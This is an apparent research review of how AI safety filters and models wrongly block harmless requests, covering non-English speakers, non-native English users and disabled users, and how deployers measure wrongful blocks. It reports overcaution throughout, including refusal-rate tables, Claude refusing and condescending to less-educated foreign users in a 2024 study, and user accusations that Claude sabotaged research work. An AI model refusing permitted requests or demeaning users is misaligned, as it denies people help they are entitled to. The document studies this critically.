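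Astroware also reports two different English rates for this test. The rate is 2.4% in the text, which would make the Hindi rate 25 times as high, and 16.1% in the table. Only the table's figure reproduces the published average. Even 16.1% is several times the rate that Astroware reports on other English tests, so these prompts are probably unusually hard. A deployed filter would be unlikely to block 61% of ordinary requests in Hindi.

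Training data can create such a gap. For an early version of the filter, Astroware translated only the harmful prompts, so the filter learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. The company then translated harmless prompts as well. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic now have rates close to that of English, so a non-Latin script alone can't explain the gap for Hindi and Thai.

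Astroware blames thin training data, saying that harmful examples made up the smallest shares of the data in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, at 28.7% and 30.1%, compared with 45.4% in English. But its own breakdown shows smaller shares for European languages (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where the filter did much better. Astroware also held back more data for testing in languages where it had little, and lost more harmful examples when the translating model refused to translate them. Either could have contributed, but the company didn't test this.

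For Indic languages, Astroware recommends training on more and cleaner examples of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Such examples already made up 55.4% of the Indic training data, the highest share of any group, so improving their quality may matter more than adding to them. A larger model helped only a little. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, flagged 68.5% of harmless Indic prompts and missed 5.8% of harmful ones, so part of the larger model's improvement came from flagging fewer prompts of both kinds.

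A different filter can make the opposite mistake in the same region, labelling harmful prompts as safe. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, on Southeast Asian languages and cultures. The filter correctly classified 87% of the cases in which both the prompt and the answer were safe. But when the prompt was harmful and the answer was safe, it labelled both as safe 41% of the time.

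### When a low false-positive rate is a bad sign

The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* includes its own test of five open systems in eleven languages. The harmless sentences were designed to resemble hate speech. Some quoted a hateful remark to condemn it, and others used swear words without attacking anyone. The hateful sentences contained no slurs or swearing, so a system couldn't catch them by matching offensive words alone. Native speakers wrote or checked the sentences, which avoids some of the problems of translated tests.

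Three of the systems were guard models, which are language models trained as safety filters. The table shows results for PolyGuard, an academic model, and for the larger of two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Language | Qwen: harmless flagged | Qwen: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
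| Mandarin and seven European languages | 23.0–31.1% | 9.3–24.3% | 58.9–65.4% | 1.4–5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models wrongly flagged harmless sentences least often in Hindi, but they also missed more hateful sentences in Hindi than in any other language, so the low rate of wrongful flags doesn't by itself show that they treat Hindi speakers best. The pattern is clearer in the smaller Qwen model, which flagged 22.7% of the harmless Hindi sentences and at least 40% of those in every other language, but missed 72.1% of the hateful Hindi ones.

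The likely reason is that the guard models could hardly interpret the test suite's Hindi, which is spelled in Latin letters, as many people write it online. The researchers tested how well each model ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones. All three scored 0.54 in Hindi, where 0.5 is chance, while the larger Qwen model scored 0.84 in English. Native speakers had little trouble with the same Hindi sentences.

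The simplest of the five systems, a list of offensive words, flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences in the test, but it also missed all of the hateful ones. Its Hindi entries were in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, and the test sentences were in a different script, so nothing matched. A deployer who looked only at the false-positive rate would wrongly conclude that the list worked perfectly in Hindi.

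For the two larger guard models, the differences in wrongful flags between languages were no greater than chance would produce, though the gaps in missed hate speech were large. The wrongful flag rates, 20–31% for Qwen and 57–69% for PolyGuard, are much too high to apply to ordinary requests, because the test sentences were difficult and the models were built to judge requests to an AI model, not to moderate hate speech.

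The three authors also have an interest in showing that existing filters rely too much on wording. Two of them founded Tuteliq AB, which makes systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and the third is a senior adviser there. They did not test any of the company's products.

### Mixed languages and Latin spelling

Many bilingual people mix two languages in one message, or type one language in another's alphabet. Filters' training data may include little of this kind of writing. Astroware set its translation model to write Hindi only in Devanagari, and acknowledges that HaloGuard only partly covers mixed languages such as Hindi-English and Tagalog-English.

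Writing a language in a different alphabet may cause more problems for models than mixing it with English. *BanglaShield* (2026) compares how models respond to the same offensive or harmful prompts in three written forms. On average, they responded appropriately to 78.3% of prompts in Bangla script, 77.0% in a mixture of Bangla and English, and 68.0% in Bangla spelled with Latin letters. Two models rarely helped with the harmful prompts in Latin letters, but mostly because they seemed unable to interpret them. These results don't measure wrongful blocks, but they suggest that a deployer in Dhaka should test filters on all three forms, because a filter that works on one may fail on another.

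### African languages

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a test in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. They used a language model to write scenarios for particular countries, with two harmless and two harmful prompts for each scenario. They then machine-translated the prompts and had native speakers check them. One harmless Swahili prompt asks how to register a charity in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The matching harmful prompt asks for a phishing email that impersonates the UN refugee agency there.

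The open filters did badly on these prompts. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the others tended to flag harmless ones. Large commercial models made far fewer errors of either kind when asked to classify the same prompts. But Azime and colleagues trained a filter with only 270 million parameters on African data, and it was competitive with models up to 30 times larger.

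They also came across some of the only evidence on how commercial systems block requests in these languages. When they asked a commercial model to judge other models' answers to the prompts, some of the requests failed or were blocked. They retried each blocked request up to three times to rule out temporary technical errors.

| Model used as judge | Harmless prompts, English | Harmless prompts, African languages | Harmful prompts, English | Harmful prompts, African languages |
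|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 of 350 (3.4%) | 40 of 370 (10.8%) | 335 of 533 (62.9%) | 408 of 576 (70.8%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 823 | 0 of 823 | 48 of 931 (5.2%) | 354 of 976 (36.3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 823 | 0 of 823 | 1 of 928 (0.1%) | 1 of 928 (0.1%) |

Fable 5 failed on harmless prompts about three times as often in African languages as in English. That gap is too large to be due to chance if the requests were independent, but factors other than language could have contributed to it. The judge had to read another model's answer, and answers in African languages were often incoherent. The counts don't separate a filter's block from the model's own refusal. The researchers also stopped using Fable 5 early because so many requests failed, so its English and African-language samples don't match exactly.

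The results for harmful prompts are also relevant because the researchers' requests were legitimate. They asked Gemini to judge whether another model had safely handled a harmful prompt, such as one asking for a phishing email. Gemini failed on these requests seven times as often in African languages as in English. If filters caused the difference, they put an extra burden on people trying to make AI safer in languages it already serves poorly.

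### Refusals by the main model

There is more research on refusals by the main model than on filters, and it doesn't support a simple rule that speakers of smaller languages get more refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often three open models refused harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones:

| Language | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 14.3% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
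| Bengali | 5.2% | 44.3% | 20.8% |
| Chinese | 8.6% | 10.2% | 5.9% |
| Czech | 7.0% | 47.9% | 11.3% |

Olmo refused seven times as many prompts in Czech as in Amharic, while Llama refused more than twice as many in Amharic as in Czech. The refusal rate therefore depends on the model as well as the language. Olmo's low rate in Amharic could be another case of a system handling a language too badly to detect what looks dangerous.

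Further training on safety examples in many languages reduced most of the rates for Apertus and Llama to about 1% or less. It helped even in languages the training did not include, such as Basque, where Apertus's rate fell from 22.1% to zero and Llama's from 22.0% to 4.9%. A provider may therefore not need separate safety data for every language, at least for refusals.

*IndicSafe* (2026) found similarly large differences between models in South Asian languages. An early Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o had the lowest refusal rates of the models tested.

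English speakers can also be refused more often. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person". Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2's training made it sensitive to particular English phrases, though they couldn't inspect the cause.

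### How little is known about commercial filters

Of the tests covered here, only the failed judging requests from AfriGuard come close to directly measuring how often the filters around a commercial model block harmless requests in each language. These requests come from a side experiment with an unusual task, and they can't show which part of the system stopped a request.

The results on refusals by commercial models are mostly reassuring. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages, with 400 responses per model in each language. GPT-4o refused none in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. Two newer OpenAI models together refused about three out of 7,200, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. But the test covers only medicine and doesn't include Claude, whose biology filters have caused the most trouble.

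Governments have also tested safeguards in several languages, but mainly to find out whether they stop harmful requests. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore-led exercise that tested two open models in ten languages. The participating institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and measured how often the models refused and how often their responses were acceptable. They didn't measure how often the models refused harmless prompts, so they could have missed excessive refusals in Farsi, for example.

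### English as a second language

A question in imperfect English poses a different problem for a filter than the same question in Thai. The English question uses mostly familiar words, but its grammar, spelling or phrasing may be unusual.

The best-known evidence on this group is from 2024 and concerns refusals by models that providers have since replaced. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short introduction from the user before each question. One was from "Alexei", who wrote in broken English about fishing and old cars in a Russian village with little schooling. They counted a refusal whenever the model didn't choose an answer.

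| User's description | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude refused less educated foreign users about three times as often as users who gave no description. Imperfect English alone doesn't seem to explain the increase, because Claude refused highly educated foreign users at almost the same rate as users who gave no description. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase for either group.

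Claude declined to tell one user when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music. It also refused a basic question about nuclear bombs that it answered when the prompt included no description of the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read responses by hand and found that Claude used condescending or mocking language towards less educated users 43.74% of the time.

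The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of second-language English. Alexei's description combined weak English with a nationality, little schooling and a list of hobbies, and any of these could have affected the answer. The questions were in standard English. Few real users introduce themselves with a description like this before asking a question. A language model also wrote most of the descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that it exaggerated them.

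*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) reports a newer test that uses more realistic writing. The researchers made 190,911 versions of real English prompts with different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 open models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but less fluent prompts got noticeably worse answers. The test covers writing tasks and measures answer quality, so it doesn't show whether a runtime filter would block more of these prompts.

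Kim and colleagues' experiment with random typos is only weak evidence about people learning English, who make other kinds of mistakes. They may choose a slightly wrong word, such as "poison" for "medicine", which could affect a safety filter's decision much more than a missing letter would.

A 2023 study found that AI-text detectors often mistake essays by non-native English writers for machine-written text. This is a serious problem for students, but it is weak evidence about runtime filters. Detectors estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text, partly from how predictable its wording is, while runtime filters estimate whether a request or an answer is harmful. Simple vocabulary could make an essay look machine-written without making it look harmful.

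Many people could face both problems. A Thai speaker whose harmless question is blocked may try again in English, but this takes time and helps only those who know enough English to ask it. Because many filters work better in English, a deployer could spare them the effort by translating requests before filtering. That would add expense and delay to every request, and a poor translation could set off the filter.

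## How do wrongful blocks affect disabled users?

Wrongful blocks can harm disabled users in three ways. A filter may flag harmless text because it mentions a disability. It may block an assistive use, such as describing a face to a blind person, because that use resembles something the provider forbids. And a block that delays most people by a minute can be much more serious for a disabled person who has no easy substitute. One large study covers the first problem, but the evidence on the other two comes mostly from interviews and individual cases. No study has turned up that counts how often filters on AI models block requests from disabled people.

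### Text that mentions a disability

Proebsting and colleagues tested five moderation services on seven datasets. Four contain short texts, mostly online comments and tweets. The other three contain longer "generative AI" texts, mainly summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers tagged texts related to nine groups: men, women, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people. They treated a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated PG-13 or lower, or the television equivalent.

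Their ratio, described earlier, compares a group's false-positive rate with the overall rate. If a filter wrongly flags 3% of all harmless texts but 9% of those about disability, the ratio is 3. For services that give a score instead of a yes-or-no flag, the researchers compared median scores.

| Service | What the ratio compares | Disability, short texts | Disability, longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
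| OpenAI moderation | False-positive rates | 0.72 | 2.88 |
| OpenAI moderation | Median scores | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| Llama Guard | False-positive rates | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Claude with a sample moderation prompt | False-positive rates | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| Google Cloud | Median scores | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Perspective | Median scores | 1.16 | 0.97 |

The Claude row describes a general model that the researchers asked to sort text into "allow" and "block", not the filters that Anthropic runs on its products.

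The abstract concludes that the services are more likely to suppress identity-related text, but the results for disability are mixed. OpenAI's service and Llama Guard flagged harmless short texts about disability less often than the average short text. Among longer texts, only OpenAI's service flagged harmless texts about disability clearly more often than average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.02 to 3.77 times the average rate.

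Even the 2.88 ratio probably overstates the effect of mentioning a disability. Film plots made up 439 of the 693 longer texts about disability, and OpenAI's service wrongly flagged film plots on any subject more often than short episode summaries. The published counts imply a false-positive rate of about 7% for film plots and 3% for all the longer texts. A group that appeared only in film plots would therefore have a ratio above 2 even if the filter treated it like every other group. Among film plots alone, no group's ratio was above 1.64.

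A higher ratio can also go with a lower chance of a wrongful flag. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 20% of all harmless short texts, so a ratio of 0.72 means it wrongly flagged about 14% of those about disability. For longer texts, the ratio was four times as high, but the service wrongly flagged only about 9% of the harmless texts about disability.

The reasons for the flags are more consistent. Services that report a category were more likely to flag text for self-harm if it was about disability. Google's service also gave text about disability high scores for "health". A high health score may just identify the topic correctly, and it causes a block only if a deployer chooses to block that topic. A self-harm flag is more worrying. OpenAI's service flagged harmless texts that included a message urging someone to see a doctor and a post about covering old scars with tattoos.

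The disability tag covers a wide range of people. The search terms included "wheelchair" and "deaf" but also "depression", "anxiety" and "schizophrenia". Text about mental illness is more likely to mention self-harm, so a single figure for disability may describe someone with depression better than someone who is deaf. A mental health charity could loosen its self-harm filter to wrongly block fewer users with mental illness, but it would then risk missing those who are in danger.

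The study also measures text about disabled people, not requests from them. These differ because a disabled user can ask for something that doesn't mention disability, such as a recipe, and a non-disabled user, such as a novelist, may write about disability often.

### What disabled people want from filters

For *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 disabled social media users and then showed them mock-ups of filters for ableist comments, which demean disabled people. These filters would control what the participants read rather than what an AI model answers, but many of the participants' worries also apply to AI models.

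Participants doubted that AI could tell abuse from ordinary talk about disability. Some disabled people call themselves "cripple", for example, but the word may be a slur when a stranger uses it. Some deaf people describe themselves as "hearing impaired", while others find the term offensive. One participant expected filters to remove too much content about disability and sex because of the stereotype that disabled people have no sex lives. Several content creators already distrusted moderation, and one said platforms had treated posts criticising "able-bodied saviors" as hate speech.

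Disabled users still wanted protection from abuse, which platforms often left up. Most preferred choosing specific kinds of abuse to filter over a single setting for ableism. They also liked content warnings, which let them decide whether to read a comment. Some asked for an undo button, a way to see what the filter had removed, and exemptions for friends.

Most participants disliked a mock-up in which AI rewrote an abusive comment more politely. Several found the rewriting patronising, and one pointed out that other people often take decisions away from disabled people. This is a good argument against image safeguards that change a prompt without telling the user, and against hidden limits on answers.

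Heung and colleagues recruited people who had already disclosed a disability online, and 14 of the 23 were creators or influencers. The study therefore gives a good account of what active users fear, but it doesn't show how often those fears come true. There is also no measure of how often the examples at inclusivedesign.ca occur. They include captions that censor words about bodies in a health lesson, and a professional network that hides posts about workplace accommodations.

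### Blind users and descriptions of faces

The best-documented case of a safeguard blocking an assistive use comes from Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. In March 2023, it began testing Be My AI, a feature that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photographs. By September, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

During the test, OpenAI began hiding faces from the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that blind testers could still get descriptions of their surroundings but not of people. The model could recognise famous people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company feared people would use it to identify others from photographs. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) gave the reasons as privacy, privacy law, and the possibility of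 biased descriptions.

In mid-September, the app went from blurring faces to rejecting any picture that contained one, as David Redmond found when he tried it with colleagues. A blind parent could no longer get a description of a child's photograph, even if the question was about the child's coat.

Be My Eyes' statement *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (18 September 2023) argued that describing a face is different from identifying the person. Without descriptions, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. Testers made the same objection to OpenAI, which acknowledged that a sighted person could get this information by "looking in a mirror".

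The objection is strongest when the picture shows the user's own face, because no bystander's privacy needs protecting, and weaker when it shows a stranger. OpenAI's concern had some basis, since Redmond reported that the app once gave someone's name unprompted. But the company's own tests later found that it could make the model refuse to identify people more than 98% of the time. If a model can reliably withhold names, a filter that rejects every face blocks far more than it needs to, and in this case nearly all of the burden fell on blind users.

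The blurring also hurt Be My Eyes. Redmond describes furious arguments in Facebook groups where people blamed the app, although OpenAI's system did the blurring. The descriptions returned the morning after the statement, shortly after Be My Eyes updated its privacy policy. Its chief executive confirmed only that the feature was working.

A week after the statement, OpenAI said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe people's features without naming them. It hoped to let blind people identify others someday, if it could deal with the privacy and bias problems. Redmond compared the dispute to one over taxis, where a blind passenger's right to travel with a guide dog outweighs a driver's objection to animals. Redmond thought society had not yet decided whether a blind person's right to a description outweighs a stranger's wish not to have AI analyse their face.

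Some assistants now describe their users' faces in great detail. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* reports that customers of Envision AI, another assistive app, use it to do their makeup and coordinate outfits. One blind man used a model to choose photographs for a dating profile and felt insecure when its descriptions didn't match his understanding of his hair and expressions. The problem for users of apps like these is now mostly wrong or unkind descriptions rather than missing ones.

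Medical images raise a different concern, because a wrong answer can injure the person who asked. In 2023, OpenAI considered GPT-4 with vision unfit for any medical purpose. Its testers found that the model could read the same kind of scan correctly one time and incorrectly another, and that it could confuse a patient's left and right sides. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the app for prescriptions or allergy checks, although reading small print is one of the tasks blind people most need help with.

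Those warnings concern an old model and are a poor guide to how assistants now handle a photograph of a rash. It is also unclear how often filters for sexual images stop a blind person from asking about a sore on their own body. A deployer that serves blind people should test its assistant on such photographs with all filters on.

### When there is no easy substitute

A block on a speech aid can leave someone unable to speak in their own voice. Joyce Esser, a British woman with motor neuron disease, used an ElevenLabs service that recreated her voice from old recordings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025) quoted her account from *MIT Technology Review*. Esser typed a message telling someone to "get your arse in gear", followed by a joke about putting on her knickers. The next day she received a warning about inappropriate language, and then the company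 banned her.

Esser's message was for her husband, according to the Latin Times. ElevenLabs apologised and restored her account after she complained. Esser says a person imposed the ban, so this was not simply a filter's block, and it isn't clear what prompted the warning. But an automated filter that stopped the same sentence would also have stopped her from saying it aloud in her own voice, whereas a podcaster who lost access to the service could record it.

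Switching to another service may be difficult for someone who can no longer speak, because they can't record new sentences and their choice depends on what they saved earlier. The MND Association's *Voice banking services comparison chart* (2025) lists the minimum number of recordings each service needs. ElevenLabs can make an instant copy from 30 seconds of speech, which may come from existing recordings.

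Blind users have substitutes when a filter blocks a request, but these can be slow or expensive. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about how they check the output of visual assistance apps. Participants compared answers from several apps, used touch and other senses, or asked sighted people they trusted. They also wanted a way to challenge wrong results directly. If a blocked request falls back to a weaker model that misreads a label, a sighted user may notice at a glance, but a blind user may have to repeat the task in another app or wait for a volunteer.

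For several other groups, not even a clear individual case has turned up:

- People with dyslexia may misspell a word as a different real word, which could change its meaning for a filter. The tests of random typos described earlier don't cover this.
- Autistic users may depend on an assistant to explain a social situation or draft a difficult message. No count exists of how often filters interrupt them.
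- People who need intimate care, and their carers, may ask about washing, catheters or sex after an injury. These questions contain words that a sexual-content filter might flag.
- People who take several medicines may ask about maximum doses, which could look like a question about self-harm.

These risks are plausible but not established. A deployer could test for them at little expense by asking disabled users to write 100 ordinary requests and counting how many the filter blocks.

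### One threshold for people with different losses

Under the threshold rule, a provider can take disabled users' losses into account and still change very little. In the earlier example, a wrongful block counted as a loss of 1 and a missed harmful request as a loss of 999, so the threshold was 0.1%. Suppose that a wrongful block is instead a loss of 20 for 2% of users, who have no easy substitute. The average loss from a wrongful block rises to 1.38, and the threshold rises only to about 0.14%. If the provider could set a separate threshold for those users, it would be about 2%.

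A request with a 1% chance of being harmful would therefore be worth blocking for most users but not for that small group. But the filter can't identify who belongs to the group, and asking users to prove a disability would make them disclose medical information to get ordinary help.

One option is to adjust the filter's threshold for a whole product. Nearly everyone who asks Be My AI for a description is blind or has low vision, so OpenAI could plan an exception for the app without examining anyone's medical records. Someone who wanted to misuse the exception could also install the app, which is a good reason to allow descriptions but still withhold names. The exception would not help disabled people who use a general chatbot.

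### What disability law asks of deployers

Disability laws mostly place duties on the business that offers a service to the public. That is often the deployer, but it can be the provider when people use the provider's own app.

| Law | What it generally requires | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| US Americans with Disabilities Act, Title III | Reasonable changes to policies, and effective communication with disabled customers | No change that would fundamentally alter the service; no undue burden in providing communication aids |
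| UK Equality Act 2010 | Reasonable adjustments when a practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage | Only steps that are reasonable for that business |
| European Accessibility Act, in force for businesses since June 2025 | Accessible design for listed products and services, including online shops and consumer banking | Exempts very small service businesses; allows a defence of disproportionate burden |

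None of these laws mentions runtime filters, so applying them to a wrongful block means reasoning from general duties. It isn't clear that any court or regulator has done so. US courts have disagreed about how far Title III applies to businesses that operate only online. The European law doesn't list chatbots as a separate service, but it could cover a chatbot that customers need in order to use an online shop or a bank.

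A filter may not satisfy the British duty even if it wrongly blocks everyone at the same rate. If it wrongly blocks 0.1% of everyone's requests but only blind customers have no other way to read a product's instructions, the blocks may still put blind customers at a substantial disadvantage. British service providers also have to anticipate disabled customers' needs, so waiting for the first complaint is risky.

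A reasonable adjustment might be a looser filter setting or an accessible alternative, such as help from an employee by text. The deployer can usually arrange either for its own filter. It can't switch off a provider's biology filter, and a court might not expect it to, but the deployer could still have to offer the customer another way to get the information.

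## How do deployers measure wrongful blocks, and what do they miss?

A deployer can count its blocks exactly, but the count doesn't show which ones were wrongful. To find out, the deployer has to read blocked requests, test the filter on requests known to be harmless, or look at what users do after a block. All three methods miss some of the harm, and none easily shows whether a filter treats one group of users worse than another.

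### Counting blocks

Counting blocks takes little effort and covers all the traffic, so it is a good way to notice a change. If blocks triple overnight, the deployer knows that either the filter or the customers' requests have changed.

Deployers risk treating every block as correct. Microsoft gives Azure customers a dashboard that plots the block rate over time and by category, and describes it as showing "trends of harmful requests from users". The dashboard can also list potentially abusive users, each with a score from 0 to 1. A nurse whose questions about overdoses keep setting off the filter could rank high on that list, though Microsoft advises deployers to check other evidence before suspending anyone.

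Deployers can also undercount or overcount the blocks themselves. Those that count only server errors will miss Claude's blocks, which return a success code. Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* describes a filter for Kong's gateway, software that passes requests between apps and models. By default, a block there returns code 400, the same as a badly formed request, and only the wording of the message differs. If a deployer counts every 400 as a block, a bug in its own app could look like a surge in blocks.

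### Reading a sample of requests

A deployer can estimate how many blocks are wrongful by having people read a random sample of them. Suppose an app has 260 blocks in a month, and its staff read 100 and judge 84 wrongful. The 95% confidence interval for the wrongful share is about 76% to 90%, or roughly 200 to 230 of the month's blocks. This estimate is precise enough for most decisions, and one person can do the reading in an afternoon.

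The labels may contain mistakes too. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined eight supposed false positives from a filter that protects AI agents. Four were plainly harmless, including a question about repairing a cracked pipe. But another was labelled harmless in the original dataset even though it requested software to hijack a vehicle's controls, so the filter was right to flag it.

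Some requests are hard for anyone to label. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of rules for detecting cyberattacks, left out the items its one human labeller couldn't decide on and reported how often that happened. It could not measure how often two labellers would disagree, and it names adding a second labeller as the most valuable improvement.

To measure a filter's miss rate, someone has to read requests it let through, not just those it blocked. Harmful requests are so rare among these that a simple random sample will probably contain none. *The Exclusion Ratchet* handles a similar problem by dividing the items its detector didn't flag into groups, labelling some from each, and multiplying each group's error rate by its size.

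Suppose a filter lets through 2,000 requests that score just below its threshold and 98,000 that score far below it. Staff read 200 from each group and find two harmful requests in the first and none in the second. They would estimate 20 missed requests, all in the first group. But finding none in 200 is compatible with a rate as high as about 1.5% in the second group, or nearly 1,500 missed requests. The deployer therefore learns a lot about borderline requests but very little about the total number missed.

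*SIRF* (2026) describes a company's system for controlling risky content, in which a second model rechecks what a simpler one has flagged and releases the cases it is confident about. The released cases equalled about 20% of the simpler model's false positives. The company withholds the absolute volumes and exact thresholds, so outsiders can't calculate how many people it still flags wrongly.

### Running the filter silently

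A silent run lets staff read the requests that the filter would have blocked, together with the answers that users received.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) shows how quickly testing a check before it can block anything can reveal mistakes. The automated check assessed the quality of an AI agent's output and included a rule against repetitive text. On the first day of testing, the rule flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The developers fixed it that day, before the check was allowed to block output. It then ran for 26 days without flagging anything.

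Those 26 days are limited evidence, because a check that wrongly flagged something on one day in ten would still have about a 6% chance of getting through them without a flag. A check that never flags anything would also have a perfect record, so the developers needed a separate test to show that theirs still caught bad output. It caught all six faults in that test and raised no false alarms on four clean cases.

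Cunningham and colleagues did their silent run in December, when many schools and laboratories close for the holidays. A run in October might have included more chemistry homework and flagged more requests.

Deployers can run some filters silently, so that the filter labels content without blocking it. Azure's filter can return severity labels even for levels it doesn't block, so a deployer that blocks only high-severity content can see what a stricter setting would have stopped. Deployers need approval to turn off all blocking while keeping the labels, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. Only Anthropic can run its biology filter silently.

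### Fixed test sets

A fixed test set contains requests that people have labelled as harmless or harmful. The deployer can run the same requests after every update, so changes in what customers ask can't affect the results.

The measured rate of wrongful blocks depends heavily on the test questions, though. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's first weapons filters wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are harder. Larger versions of the filter generally made fewer mistakes, so the smaller ones probably weren't capable enough to classify the harder chemistry correctly. The same filter might suit a school but would be unusable for a chemical company.

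*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes, filters that read a model's internal activity and need little compute. Some probes seldom blocked harmless requests on one benchmark but blocked most of them in another set, which paired each harmless request with a harmful one on the same topic. Even the study's reference versions blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 harmless requests.

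Deployers can measure the damage better by giving the same model the same tasks with and without the filter. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic published such a comparison for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable, which has stricter filters, scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. This comparison measures failed work instead of blocked requests, but few deployers can repeat it because only vetted customers can use Mythos.

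### What the Opus 4.7 complaints can prove

In April 2026, Claude Code users filed more than 30 public reports on GitHub about blocks on seemingly harmless content. The figure comes from a Register article summarised in SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. Users blamed an updated filter on Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released.

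Complaints like these are useful for finding specific faults. Users said that Claude refused prompts in Russian, blocked material for a cybersecurity course, and ignored approved exemptions when they used the API. One report is enough to prove a fault if someone else can reproduce it. For example, a developer could send the same harmless requests in Russian and English and compare the results.

The complaints can't show how often the filter was wrong, because the share of blocked users who complain is unknown. If one in ten files a report, 30 reports represent 300 blocked users, but if one in 1,000 does, they represent 30,000. The rise in complaints doesn't show that the filter got worse either, because Claude Code may have gained users. SC Media reports that the rise began in October 2025, months before Opus 4.7 came out, so the new model's filter can't explain all of it.

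Many users were also annoyed with Claude before Opus 4.7 was released, and angry users are probably more likely to report a block. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from heavy users who thought Claude had got worse. Anthropic later traced some of the trouble to a lower default for how much effort the model puts into a task, which it reversed on 7 April, and to a change on 26 March that made the model lose its earlier reasoning.

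The GitHub count also leaves out complaints made elsewhere. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, a user reported that Anthropic's usage policy had blocked requests as simple as changing a flag from true to false. Cursor is a deployer, so its customers complain to Cursor. The user named both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 as the model, which shows that it can be hard to tell which system a complaint is about.

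Some complaints that sound like wrongful blocks have a different cause. *Anthropic, Seen by Users as 'Sabotaging' Work, Argues It's Just 'Overcaution'* (Pearl, 2026) describes machine-learning researchers who accused Claude of sabotaging their work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. If so, a runtime filter played no part in those results.

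A new rule can produce complaints too. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reports that developers were blocked from game work that clients had commissioned. A more accurate filter wouldn't help them if the rule has no exception for commissioned work.

Appeals, unlike complaints, produce a decision about whether the block was wrongful. But the people who appeal are those who know they can and have the time, so if reviewers reverse 60% of appealed blocks, the share of all blocks that are wrongful could be much higher or lower.

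### Retries and people who give up

A deployer can learn about users who never complain by looking at what they do after a block. If someone rewords a blocked question and gets an answer, the original was probably harmless. But it could also have come from an attacker who found a way past the filter, so someone still has to read a sample of these cases. Users who accept a weaker model's answer may never retry, even if that answer wasted an hour of their time.

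A deployer that counts every user who leaves after a block may overstate the filter's effect, because people also leave after getting a good answer. It can get a comparison by running the filter silently, so that it flags requests without stopping them. If 40% of users leave after a block and 25% leave after a similar request flagged in the silent run, the block probably drove away about 15% of the users it affected.

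Some customers keep their accounts but take part of their work elsewhere. Pietro Schirano, one of the developers Pearl describes, built a tool that sends work meant for Claude to other companies' models. A deployer that counts only cancelled accounts would miss this.

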